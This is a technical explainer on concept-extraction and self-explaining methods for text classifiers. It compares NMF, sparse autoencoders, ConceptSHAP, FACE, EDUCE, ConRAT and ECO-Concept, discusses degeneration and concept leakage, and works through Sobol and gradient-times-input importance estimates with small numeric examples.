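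*Interpreto*, by Poché and colleagues, makes it fairly easy to try several methods on the same data. It offers 15 options through one interface, including all the methods in the table and a baseline that treats each number in the activation as a concept. The library splits a classifier in two, collects the activations, learns the concepts, attaches words or labels to them and estimates their importance. A small run takes minutes on a consumer graphics card, though large autoencoders can take hours. The options that the paper names group activations without using the classifier's predictions, and the library estimates importance only after the concepts are fixed.

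### How many concepts to ask for

All of these methods need a number of concepts, or a setting that controls it. In the five-excerpt example, NMF with one concept returns (1, 1, 1), general praise. With the rebuilt activations, the prediction for E1 changes to unfavourable and the prediction for E4 to favourable. The fit is exact with two concepts and stays exact with three, but with three, (2, 2, 2) can become a concept of its own. E5 is then either a mixture of acting and humour or a pure case of a new concept.

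Adding concepts never raises the lowest achievable rebuilding error, so that error alone can't identify the right number. Researchers mostly choose the number by experience. Jourdan and colleagues used 20 concepts to explain a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews and 5 for their recurrent network. They also compared 10 with 20 concepts on beer reviews, where people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, they searched all the concepts for the one that best matched the marked passages. With 20 concepts, agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 59.7 to 69.4 for appearance, fell slightly for aroma (38.9 to 37.7) and taste (50.9 to 48.4), and hardly changed for palate. This is weak support for the larger number, since a bigger set offers more candidates for each match.

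For *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues tried seven numbers of concepts between 3 and 500 and chose one for each dataset and method using separate samples. The best number was often very high. They attribute this to their display, which left out concepts with less than about 5% of the total importance for every class, so a large set of concepts didn't make the explanation long. In *FACE*, Bhusal and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 50 for an image classifier. Two measures of faithfulness, based on deleting and inserting concepts, rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off on two of their datasets.

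A sensible approach is to run the method with several numbers of concepts, note where recovery accuracy stops improving, and check which concepts still appear when the number changes from, say, 15 to 25. A concept that appears at only one setting may be a piece of a broader concept or a merger of two narrower ones, and its importance will depend on which of these it is.

### When the answer is unique

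Even with the number of concepts fixed, the same method can return different concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data found very different concepts when the random starting numbers changed. They ask under what conditions only one set of concepts is possible.

This approach treats concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations. Two sets of concepts are alternatives if they would generate exactly the same distribution of activations. The theorem rules out every way of remixing the concepts that doesn't fit both the assumptions about how concepts occur in texts and the assumptions about how they combine into activations.

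If concepts combine by weighted addition and no two combinations of scores give the same activation, ICA can still identify the concepts only up to a reversible linear remix. If the scores are also independent and equally spread out, the remix can only be a rotation or reflection. When the scores are normally distributed, rotations can't be ruled out, because the cloud of points looks the same from every side. If at most one concept has normally distributed scores, only the order and sign of the concepts remain undetermined.

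Sparsity can also make the concepts unique, apart from their order and scale, without assuming independence. This holds if no text contains more than s concepts, every combination of up to s concepts occurs, and no vector in any set of 2s concept vectors is a weighted sum of the others. The number 2s comes from comparing two descriptions of the same activation. Each uses at most s vectors, so subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2s vectors that equals zero. The third condition rules this out unless the two descriptions are identical.

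These results hold for unlimited data that fit the assumptions exactly. Ordinary autoencoders don't enforce the condition on sets of 2s vectors, though a researcher can check it afterwards. Many also only discourage extra concepts with a penalty. A real collection of reviews won't contain every combination of concepts. The assumptions are probably false for most text classifiers, and Squires and Ravikumar list that case as an unsolved problem.

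They don't cover NMF, but the five-excerpt example shows that the uniqueness of an NMF solution can depend on which excerpts are in the pool. With E3 in the pool there was one answer, and without E3 and E4 there was a continuous range. The usual procedures for NMF can also miss the best solution, because they improve U and W step by step from a starting guess and may stop at a solution that no small change improves. Repeating the run from several starting points is an easy way to check for this.

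A unique answer isn't necessarily useful. In the full pool, for example, the humour vector is unique but has no effect on any prediction. Convex NMF, another option in *Interpreto*, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. On the reduced pool, this leaves only directions that occur among E1, E2 and E5, which makes the answer unique, but that answer is the misleading pair (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2).

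### Bringing the prediction into the grouping

Methods designed only to reconstruct activations give equal weight to every number in them, including numbers that the head doesn't use. In the one-concept case, NMF produced (1, 1, 1), which has a total squared error of 20 and changes two of the five predictions. Using the acting vector alone, with the best non-negative score for each excerpt, raises the error to 28.8 but leaves all five predictions unchanged. Acting is therefore the better single concept for explaining the predictions. To account for this, several methods add the predictions to the training objective.

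**ConceptSHAP**, introduced by Yeh and colleagues in 2020, trains its concepts for completeness, meaning that the concept scores should contain enough information to recover the classifier's predictions. In the version used in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, a text's score for a concept is the product of its activation and the concept vector, or zero if that product falls below a threshold. A small network with 512 hidden units rebuilds the activation from the scores, and the rest of the classifier makes a prediction from the rebuilt activation. Two further loss terms pull each concept vector towards its nearest activations and push the concept vectors away from each other.

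A complete set of concepts includes everything the predictions need, at least on the texts used to check it. But completeness is a property of the whole set, and more than one set can have it, because any remix of the concepts that rebuilds the same activations also reproduces the same predictions. In the example, acting and humour form a complete set, and so do the two SVD directions, although the two sets give different accounts of humour. The choice between these sets depends on the other terms, which can disagree. On the reduced pool, the term that separates concepts favours humour over (2, 2, 2), because (2, 2, 2) lies closer to acting, but the term that pulls vectors towards real activations favours (2, 2, 2), because E5 lies exactly on it.

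The rebuilding network can also combine the scores in complicated ways before they reach the classifier, so success shows that the scores contain the relevant information, but not that each concept has a simple effect.

**HI-Concept** (2024) builds on ConceptSHAP and adds a reward for concepts that influence the classifier's predictions. During training, the program removes random subsets of concepts, measures how much the predictions change, and adjusts the concepts to make the change larger. In the experiments, this reward, called the causal term, started only halfway through training to keep the process stable. It also slowed training, because each removal requires another pass through the classifier's later layers.

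Unlike completeness, the term gives some assurance that removing a concept will affect the output. But it also means that a high score on a removal test is partly a result of training, which searched for vectors with large effects. A high score for a concept found without this reward would be a discovery about the classifier.

Rewarding influence can even hide the fact that a concept has no effect. On the reduced pool of E1, E2 and E5, humour and (2, 2, 2) fit equally well. Removing humour from E5 leaves (2, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Removing (2, 2, 2) leaves nothing, so the output falls to −2, which flips the prediction. A term that rewards influence will therefore select (2, 2, 2), which mixes the acting into the humour concept, and the researcher will not learn that humour has no effect on the classifier's output.

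*Unveiling Decision-Making* introduces ClassifSAE, which adds a one-layer classifier to a sparse autoencoder. The new classifier learns to reproduce the original classifier's labels from a chosen subset of the concepts, while the remaining concepts only help rebuild the autoencoder's input. Because the subset is small, training tends to fill it with concepts that help predict the label. After training, the researcher keeps the subset and sets the other concepts to zero.

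The other addition is a penalty on concepts that are active on too many texts. With small datasets, the autoencoder is trained on the same texts many times, and some of its concepts become active on a large share of them. For each concept, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of its scores in a batch, excluding the largest scores up to a target rate. The experiments used batches of 500 texts and a target rate of 10%, so the 50 largest scores were excluded. An ordinary autoencoder's concepts were active on average on 18% to 45% of texts, depending on the language model. With both additions, the averages were between 8% and 10%.

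That figure results from the setting, so it isn't evidence that the classifier's concepts are rare. If half the reviews in a dataset express general approval, the penalty discourages a single concept for it, and the program may split it into narrower concepts. These may be easier to read, but the classifier could still be responding to general approval.

ClassifSAE doesn't run the original classifier's later layers while it learns concepts. With the largest language model in the comparison and news articles as the data, it took 14 minutes, while ConceptSHAP took 46 and HI-Concept took 84. But the new classifier may reach the same labels in a different way. For example, the acting score minus the humour score plus 0.5 is positive for E1, E2 and E5 and negative for E3 and E4, which reproduces all five labels. This formula treats humour as evidence against a film, although humour has no effect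 in the real head. Good performance by the new classifier therefore shows that the chosen concepts predict the labels, but the researcher has to examine the original classifier to find out whether it uses them.

**FACE.** FACE keeps NMF and the original head. Its objective is

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(original predictions ‖ rebuilt predictions)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning that they are identical. The number λ controls how much the predictions count relative to the activations. Bhusal and colleagues justify the extra term by pointing out that the head can magnify a small error. If an error lies in a direction with large weights, a nearly perfect copy of the activation can still produce a different prediction.

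Replacing a classifier's activations with CRAFT's reconstructions can change its predictions. Among images of trains that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, it recognised only 40% from the activations rebuilt with CRAFT, but all of them from those rebuilt with FACE. With CRAFT, it still labelled English springer spaniels correctly, but its probabilities changed considerably, which a count of correct labels would not show.

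Unlike the other objectives, this one comes with a mathematical bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most the square root of twice the divergence, so the bound is tighter when training achieves a lower divergence. On CelebA, a dataset of faces with four classes in these experiments, one network's average divergence was 0.021, so on average at most about a tenth of the probability could move between classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average divergence was 0.220, which allows about a third to move. CRAFT's divergence there was only slightly higher for that network, at 0.240, but for another network it was 0.400, compared with 0.221 for this objective.

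Anyone using FACE would also have to tune the weight λ for each dataset. On ImageNet and on COCO, another image collection, even a weight of 0.00001 improved the faithfulness scores, and weights above about 1,000 made them much worse. On CelebA, the scores kept improving up to about 100,000.

The bound covers the prediction made from all the concepts together and guarantees nothing about any one of them. On the reduced pool, both pairs of vectors rebuild the activations exactly, so the divergence is zero for both and nothing in FACE's method favors either pair. Bhusal and colleagues report that FACE's most important concept for rabbits was fur, while CRAFT's was the head, and they consider FACE's answer closer to the classifier's reasoning. This is plausible because FACE preserves the overall prediction better, but that doesn't settle it, since fur and heads appear together in most pictures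 of rabbits.

The evidence for FACE also comes only from convolutional networks that process images. Its formula needs only non-negative activations and a head through which one can compute gradients, so in principle it could be applied to a text classifier with an added ReLU. But Bhusal and colleagues warn that moving to transformers, which BERT and most current text classifiers use, is not straightforward. They didn't test whether people find FACE's concepts easier or harder to understand.

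### Grouping whole texts and displaying excerpts

These methods also differ in what they group. COCKATIEL groups excerpts when the researcher cuts texts into sentences, so the examples it displays can come from the group. The concepts in *ConSim* come from whole texts, with fragments added for some datasets. In *Unveiling Decision-Making*, ClassifSAE and the four methods compared with it learn from one activation per text. The tweets in the two tweet datasets average 19 and 23 words, but the film reviews average 234. Any words or excerpts shown for a concept learned from one activation per text are an interpretation added later.

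Working with whole texts avoids the problem of isolated excerpts. But a long review resembles E5 more than E1 or E3, so a pool of whole reviews may contain few texts about humour alone, the kind that ruled out (2, 2, 2). A concept learned from whole reviews may therefore be a bundle of opinions that reviewers tend to express together. If the display shows only a short passage about the jokes, readers will think the concept is humour. A quick check is to delete the passage and score the rest of the review. If the score is still high, the passage is a poor example of the concept, even if it comes from the highest-scoring review.

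## Classifiers trained to select their own excerpts

A self-explaining classifier selects its own excerpts, so it can avoid the mismatch between concepts learned from whole reviews and the short excerpts shown for them. In *EDUCE*, Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019) built an early text classifier of this kind. They trained it on texts labeled with their usual categories and set a maximum number of concepts, ten in most experiments.

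### How EDUCE reaches a prediction

First, a recurrent network processes the whole text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. For each concept, one set of weights turns these vectors into a probability that each word starts the excerpt, and the program samples a start word. The program then rules out any end word that would make the excerpt shorter than 3 words or longer than 10, and uses another set of weights to sample from the remaining words in the same way. Each concept gets one excerpt, but several concepts can share the same one.

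The classifier then decides whether each concept is present, using only that concept's excerpt. It averages the excerpt's word vectors to get s. These are fixed, ready-made vectors, so they don't depend on the surrounding text. The probability that concept c is present is

p(z = 1) = σ(α · s)

where α is a list of weights learned for that concept and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program samples z, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent.

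Finally, a linear layer adds up each category's weights for the concepts that are present and predicts the category with the highest total. In Bouchacourt and Denoyer's example, a news story contains "retail sales bounced back", which triggers one concept, and "the government said", which triggers another. The phrase "a midsummer slump" does not trigger a third concept. The classifier predicts Business using only the presence or absence of these three concepts.

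So far, two concepts could easily end up with much the same excerpts. To prevent this, an auxiliary classifier receives the averaged vector of every excerpt that triggered a concept and has to identify which concept it was. This needs no human labels, because the concept's number serves as the label. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the auxiliary classifier's errors count. Its errors are rare when each concept's excerpts resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts. Sampling an excerpt blocks the usual gradient, so the selector learns by reinforcement: choices followed by a low total loss become more likely.

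### What EDUCE achieved

On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, EDUCE classified 87.5% of stories correctly, compared with 92.08% for a recurrent network that predicted from the whole text. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, EDUCE classified 97.0% correctly and the recurrent network 98.75%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from forcing the prediction through ten yes-or-no values, since EDUCE without the concept loss still reached only 88.2% on AG News.

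Bouchacourt and Denoyer also tested how distinct the concepts were. They collected the excerpts that triggered concepts in the test texts, trained a new classifier on some of them to identify which concept each had triggered, and tested it on the rest. On AG News, it was right 78% of the time, against 31% when they trained EDUCE without the concept loss. When they instead penalised the number of present concepts, it was right 56% of the time, and the accuracy of the news predictions fell to 86.3%.

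However, concepts can be distinct without being meaningful. On DBpedia the same test gave 82.4%, but one of the published concepts has the excerpts "is a village", "is a genus of crane fly" and "was a montenegrin serb boxer". Another has "apple . in", "animator . he" and "catcher . he". A classifier can tell these groups apart by their small words and punctuation, regardless of what the texts are about.

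The results on beer reviews look better. Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a version to predict ratings for four aspects of each beer and an overall rating. In the best training run, 97.09% of the words selected for one concept fell in passages that people had marked as being about appearance, and another concept reached 92.39% for smell. Excerpts for the appearance concept included "creamy tan head" and "beautiful golden-amber color". When they trained a separate model for each aspect, an average of 81% of the selected words matched for appearance and 50% for palate, while the rationale method of Lei and colleagues reached 96.3% and 80.2%. In some of the palate runs, one concept collected numbers, as in "12 ounce bottle", which seem unrelated to how a beer feels in the mouth.

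### ConRAT and SelfExplain

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, criticise EDUCE's accuracy and doubt that its concepts are interpretable. Their classifier, ConRAT, selects only a start word for each concept and takes a fixed number of words from there, such as 10 or 20. It also marks each concept as present or absent. A second recurrent network then takes the excerpts for the concepts marked present and turns each into scores for the categories. The classifier combines these scores using one weight per concept.

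In EDUCE, a present concept has the same effect whatever its excerpt, whereas in ConRAT, a concept about taste can count for or against a beer, depending on the words. A reader of ConRAT's output therefore needs the excerpt as well as the concept. ConRAT's constraints also differ from EDUCE's. One penalty discourages excerpts that overlap in the text, and another discourages concepts with similar vectors. An optional third term trains ConRAT to imitate a "teacher" network that reads the whole text.

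Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT only on overall beer ratings, with ten concepts, and kept the five that overlapped least. With 20-word excerpts, it matched the teacher's accuracy of 91.4%. Its excerpts also agreed with people's marks for the five aspects better than the best rival's did (44.9 against 34.8 out of 100), even though the rival had learned from each aspect's own ratings. But in an experiment with five 10-word concepts, removing the overlap penalty raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% while reducing the share of selected words that matched people's marks from 47.6% to 31.5%. Antognini and Faltings attribute the extra accuracy to spurious correlations, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that the excerpts are good.

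SelfExplain, a looser design by Rajagopal and colleagues, takes its excerpts from syntax trees, so it doesn't have to learn where they start and end. It adds two layers to a pretrained network. One scores each phrase in the text by comparing the phrase's vector with the vector for the whole text. The other searches the training data for the five or ten phrases most similar to the whole-text vector. Both layers also learn to predict the category, and their errors count towards the training loss. On sentences from film reviews, SelfExplain was 95.1% accurate, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network.

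SelfExplain still makes its final prediction from the whole-text vector, so it doesn't predict only through its phrases. Rajagopal and colleagues report that the added layers almost always predict the same category as the main layer. This agreement shows that the phrases are compatible with the prediction, but the main layer may have reached it in another way.

They also trained a separate classifier on the explanations alone. It was 84% accurate with phrases from the text and 93% accurate with phrases retrieved from the training data, compared with 90% for the full text. They suggest that the retrieved phrases help to disambiguate the text. The phrases may instead pass on the network's own prediction. The network retrieves phrases by their similarity to a vector that it also uses to predict the category, so an unfavourable review will tend to retrieve negative phrases. For a review criticising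 the narrative, it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", neither of which was in the review.

### ECO-Concept

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, replace the choice of an excerpt with slot attention, in which concepts compete for each word. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, encodes the text with RoBERTa and learns 20 concept vectors. It computes

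A = φ((W₁C)(W₂X)ᵀ / √D)

where C holds the concept vectors, X holds the word vectors, D is the length of each vector, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The function φ divides each word's attention among the concepts and gives most of them nothing. In "the acting is superb", for example, "superb" might give 0.9 of its attention to praise for the acting and 0.1 to another concept. The classifier adds up each concept's attention over all the words, and a linear layer predicts the category from the 20 totals. Readers see the words that received the most attention.

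Two penalties serve roughly the same purpose as EDUCE's auxiliary classifier, by keeping each concept's strongest examples similar to each other and different concepts apart. Language models then check whether the concepts can be described. GPT-4o receives ten top examples of a concept, with the attention on each word, and writes a summary. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses only the summary to highlight the relevant words in other examples. The difference between its highlights and the real attention is another penalty, weighted more heavily for concepts with more influence on the predictions. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes the attention on those examples towards zero. Sun and colleagues repeat the cycle until the summaries stop changing, which took no more than three rounds.

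ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets. Both scored 93.7% on IMDB film reviews and 94.1% on AG News, and on restaurant reviews ECO-Concept scored 69.7% against 68.2%. Sun and colleagues also report good coherence scores and a human study in its favour. So EDUCE's loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. The result also means that 20 numbers can hold nearly all the information RoBERTa needs for these tasks, but some of that information may not belong to the concepts in the summaries.

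### Are these classifiers faithful by construction?

Antognini and Faltings call ConRAT's selections faithful "by definition", and the claim is right for the last step of such a classifier. EDUCE's linear layer receives only the concept values, so its weights give the exact effect of switching a concept off. But the selector has already processed the whole text, and its choice of excerpt can carry information that isn't part of the excerpt's meaning.

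EDUCE's excerpts could mislead readers about why it made a prediction. Suppose its selector has learned to weigh praise for the acting against complaints about the plot, and is given the film review "The acting is superb. The plot drags. We saw it on a rainy Tuesday". For one concept, it could select "We saw it on" when the praise outweighs the complaints and "a rainy Tuesday" when the complaints outweigh the praise. The presence detector could respond to "saw", and the linear layer could treat that concept as strong evidence for "favourable". Readers would see excerpts such as "we saw it on" and "we saw this at", and would reasonably conclude that the classifier relies on the circumstances of the viewing. The linear layer does rely on that concept, but the explanation omits the opinions that decided the prediction.

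The concept loss wouldn't prevent this, because it counts only excerpts that trigger a concept, and those all look alike. One yes-or-no value can transmit a two-way prediction, and ten such values allow 1,024 combinations.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call the equivalent failure in rationales degeneration. In their simplest example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one category and the last word for the other. The rationale is as short as possible and predicts the category perfectly, but explains nothing. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), a later analysis of learned selectors, shows that penalizing the number of selected features can make this problem worse, and proves that the preferred solution under such a penalty is a code that uses a single feature. It also points out that selectors can omit features that determine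 which other features matter. In "Nobody could claim that the acting is superb", for example, a selector could leave out the praise because of the first three words. The negation would then affect the prediction without appearing in the rationale.

Yu and colleagues also produced the failure on beer reviews. They compared the selector of Lei and colleagues with one that also received the category predicted by a full-text classifier. They then added a third network, which tried to predict the category from the unselected words, and trained the selector to leave as little evidence as possible in those words. The first two columns of figures below are for full reviews, with 10% of the words selected. The last column is for a harder set that contained only sentences about appearance.

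| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Selected words that people had marked | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1% | 86.1% | 74.6% |
| The same, with third network | 83.5% | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| Receives predicted category | 87.1% | 68.4% | 85.8% |
| The same, with third network | 86.2% | 85.7% | 73.6% |

A classifier given the full reviews reached 87.6% accuracy. The selector that received the predicted category was almost as accurate, but it chose much worse words and left most of the useful evidence out of the rationale. For a review of a beer that looked "like swamp water", it selected ". looks", "no" and "no". The third network largely corrected these problems but slightly reduced accuracy.

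Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that a selector can mislead the network that reads its selections even when it isn't trained to convey the category. They trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review, then trained a predictor on those excerpts. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, so the selected words contained little sentiment. The predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly learned coincidences. In ordinary training, the selector also learns from the predictor's results, so it can reinforce an early coincidence until its choice of words encodes the category.

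### Proposed remedies

The third network works best when a short selection can contain all the evidence. A long film review may contain twenty opinions, too many for a few ten-word excerpts to cover. Antognini and Faltings also blame unstable training for the network's weak results in their comparison.

Other remedies make codes harder to learn or less useful. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a rival selector to find equally convincing words in texts from the wrong category. The rival can easily find a comma in any text, so using commas as a code gives the original selector no advantage. *FR* (2022) makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, making it harder for the predictor to classify texts reliably from uninformative words. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) adds noise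 to the selected text during training.

Liu and colleagues use an attack to test the predictor and then to correct it. A second selector, the attacker, searches each text for words that make the predictor give the wrong category. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "favourable", the attacker can select full stops from unfavourable reviews. The predictor then learns to give even odds to whatever the attacker selects. On one beer dataset, this training raised the excerpts' agreement with the passages people had marked from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. The attack often succeeded against the ordinary predictor, but after the extra training it succeeded about half the time, which is close to chance. A successful attack doesn't always reveal a code, since the attacker can also select a real complaint from a favourable review.

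Using more powerful encoders hasn't solved the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which pretrained networks selected poor rationales. In Liu and colleagues' tests on beer appearance, their best method scored 57.7 with a small recurrent network and 33.6 with BERT.

Most of these experiments concern classifiers that read the selected words, as ConRAT does. They show only that EDUCE could develop a code, not that it did. A researcher could check by running EDUCE's presence detector on every possible excerpt. This takes fairly little compute, because the detector needs only an average of word vectors, and a 40-word news story has just 276 excerpts of 3 to 10 words. The check would find stories where EDUCE marks a concept absent even though an excerpt it didn't select would trigger the detector. Some of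 these cases will be harmless, because the detector has had little training on excerpts that the selector rarely chooses. But if they are much more common in one category than another, the selector is probably conveying its own prediction through its choice of excerpts.

### Concept leakage

ECO-Concept uses attention totals instead of choosing an excerpt, but these totals can encode the category in a similar way. RoBERTa's vector for "Tuesday" depends on the whole review, so the attention on that word could be slightly higher when the review is favourable. This would be concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes inter-concept leakage, where one concept's value carries information beyond its own label, from task leakage, where the value carries more information about the category than the true concept would. *If Concept Bottlenecks are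 the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a value meant to record "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps predict "male". Leakage doesn't directly lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, which is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 to leave less room for extra information. However, Sinha and Zhang cite a study in which binary values leaked more than continuous ones. EDUCE's values are already binary, and rounding does not stop a selector from setting the value according to the category.

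Researchers can measure leakage if they know the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the classifier's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. Any surplus must come from other information. EDUCE and ECO-Concept have no true concept labels, but a researcher could run a rough substitute for this test on ECO-Concept by replacing its attention with GPT-4o-mini's highlights, which depend only on the written summaries, and retraining the linear layer on the new totals. If accuracy stayed near 94% on AG News, the summaries would account for most of what the classifier uses. A large fall would mean the attention carries information missing from the summaries, or that the highlighting is poor.

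### Explaining a different classifier

Even a perfectly faithful self-explaining classifier explains only its own predictions. A company that already sorts complaints with an ordinary network can't learn why that network rejected a complaint by training EDUCE on the same data. On AG News, the gap in accuracy means that EDUCE and the full-text network must disagree on at least 4.6% of the stories, and possibly as many as 20.4%. Equally accurate classifiers can also disagree. ECO-Concept and RoBERTa each get 5.9% of the stories wrong, so they would disagree on 11.8% if their errors never coincided. Training the new classifier to imitate the old one, as ConRAT does with its teacher, would reduce the disagreements, but the two could reach the same answers for different reasons.

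Sun and colleagues reply that with post-hoc methods, the classifier never encountered the extracted concepts during training, so nothing guarantees that it uses them. This is a good reason to test the concepts, which a researcher can do by intervening inside the classifier. EDUCE didn't encounter "politics" or "finance" during training either. It learned ten yes-or-no values, and Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpreted them afterwards by reading the excerpts. ECO-Concept comes closer to meeting its own standard, because the written summaries do influence its training. That may be a reason to prefer it when choosing a classifier for a new task, but explaining a decision that another classifier has already made still requires a post-hoc method.

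## Ranking the concepts and describing them

A company that extracts concepts from its complaints classifier may end up with 20 unnamed vectors and no indication of which ones affect the predictions. Ranking is a separate step from grouping because factorisation finds vectors that rebuild the activations, and a network can represent things that its head doesn't use. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on grass. The grass may be an important part of the activation even if the network doesn't need it to recognise the dog. Jourdan and colleagues add that the concepts people find relevant often differ from the ones the classifier uses, so a ranking gives some protection against confirmation bias.

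### Masking the concept scores

COCKATIEL estimates importance by reducing the concept scores at random. For each concept in an excerpt, the program draws a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the concept score by it. A mask of 1 leaves the concept unchanged, and a mask of 0 removes it. The program then rebuilds the activation from the reduced scores, runs the head on it, and records the output Y. According to Jourdan's thesis, Y is the logit of the observed class, which is the head's total for that class before conversion to a probability.

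After many such runs, the program estimates the total Sobol index of each concept i:

Sᵀᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and E is an average. The numerator is the variance of the output when only concept i's mask varies, averaged over many settings of the other masks. An index of 0 means that varying the concept's mask never changes the output.

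Jourdan and colleagues use the Jansen estimator, a shortcut that compares pairs of runs whose masks differ only for concept i and takes half the average squared difference between their outputs as the numerator. They also use quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly than random draws and so needs fewer runs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues used 32 sets of masks in their experiments. With 20 concepts, that would take at least 32 × 21 = 672 runs, but only of the head.

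In the five-excerpt example, "A decent cast and decent jokes" (E5) scores 1 for acting and 1 for humour. One unit of acting adds 3 to the output, one unit of humour adds 0, and the head starts from −2, so the masked output is 3M₁ − 2. All the variance comes from the acting mask, M₁, so acting has a total index of 1 and humour has 0, even though both concepts are equally present in the excerpt. For "It has some good jokes" (E3), which contains only humour, the output is −2 whatever the masks are. The variance is zero, so the index is 0/0, which is undefined. A program has to skip such excerpts or set their indices to zero.

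The index can't correct a poor factorisation. On the reduced pool, NMF can return (2, 2, 2) instead of the humour vector, and that misleading "decent jokes" concept would then have a total index of 1 for E5.

### Concepts that work together

A concept's effect may depend on which other concepts are present. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, separate a concept's own effect from these interactions by comparing the total index with the first-order index:

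Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Mᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Here one averages over all the other masks first, and then measures how much that average changes with concept i alone. (Their paper masks parts of images and texts, but the same formulas apply to concept scores.)

Suppose a head outputs 1 when a review both praises the jokes and mentions children, and 0 otherwise. The output is then the product of the two concepts' masks, M₁M₂. Each mask is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the output equals 1 in a quarter of the runs and its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

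The average output is 1/2 when the jokes mask is on and 0 when it is off. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, and dividing it by the output's total variance, 3/16, gives jokes a first-order index of 1/3. Switching the jokes mask produces a variance of 1/4 when the children mask is on and 0 when the children mask is off. The average of these is 1/8, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a total index of 2/3. The children concept has the same two values. The difference of 1/3 between a concept's two indices is the interaction, which counts towards both concepts' totals, so the totals add up to more than 1.

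If either concept were enough to produce an output of 1, the indices would again be 1/3 and 2/3. But removing the concepts one at a time from a review that contains both would not change the output, so both would look irrelevant. Fel, Cadène and colleagues give a similar example with pictures of faces, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely lower the score but hiding both lowers it a lot.

These values also depend on how the masks are drawn. If they are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in COCKATIEL, the product example gives a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7. Indices from different masking schemes therefore aren't comparable, and a statement such as "this concept explains 57% of the variance" holds only for the masking scheme used.

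A total index doesn't identify which other concepts are involved in an interaction, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out. It doesn't show the direction of an effect either. In the first film-review classifier, praise for the acting contributed 6 to the review's total and complaints about the plot contributed −3, but their total indices are 0.8 and 0.2. Both indices are positive, and a contribution twice the size gets an index four times as large, because variance depends on the squares of the contributions.

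Sobol indices assume that the inputs vary independently. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that they can mislead when the inputs depend on each other, because part of one input's index then comes from its dependence on another. COCKATIEL's masks are independent by design, so they satisfy this assumption. But the masks can separate concepts that always occur together in real reviews, and a head with several layers may produce odd outputs for combinations it has never received.

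In Jourdan and colleagues' ranking, three concepts accounted for most of the importance in each class of the RoBERTa film-review classifier. In the older recurrent network, one concept accounted for most of it in each class, and that concept was mostly general positive or negative language. They conclude that the recurrent network represents reviews in a more basic way. This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from their choice to extract 20 concepts from RoBERTa and only 5 from the recurrent network.

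### Gradient times input

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues use a much cheaper estimate:

φᵢ(u) = uᵢ × ∂Y/∂uᵢ

where uᵢ is the score of concept i in the text and ∂Y/∂uᵢ is the gradient, or how fast the output rises as that score rises. The gradient alone, which TCAV relies on, would be 3 for acting in all five excerpts, including E3, which contains no acting. It also depends on the arbitrary scale of the concept. If NMF doubled the acting vector and halved its scores, the gradient would rise from 3 to 6. Multiplying by the score solves both problems.

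Gradient times input is exact when the head is linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. One unit of concept i then always changes the output by the same amount, cᵢ, and

Y = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + b

Gradient times input gives uᵢcᵢ, which is exactly how much the output would fall if one removed the concept. For the first film review, the values are 6, −3 and 0, which add up to the head's total of 3.

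Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that with a linear head, no other ranking does better on three tests that remove or add concepts and record the output. The proof takes the concept vectors as given, so two sets of concepts can give different results that are each optimal for their own set. For E3, both NMF concepts get 0, while the SVD concepts (general praise, and acting as opposed to humour) get 1.5 and −1.5.

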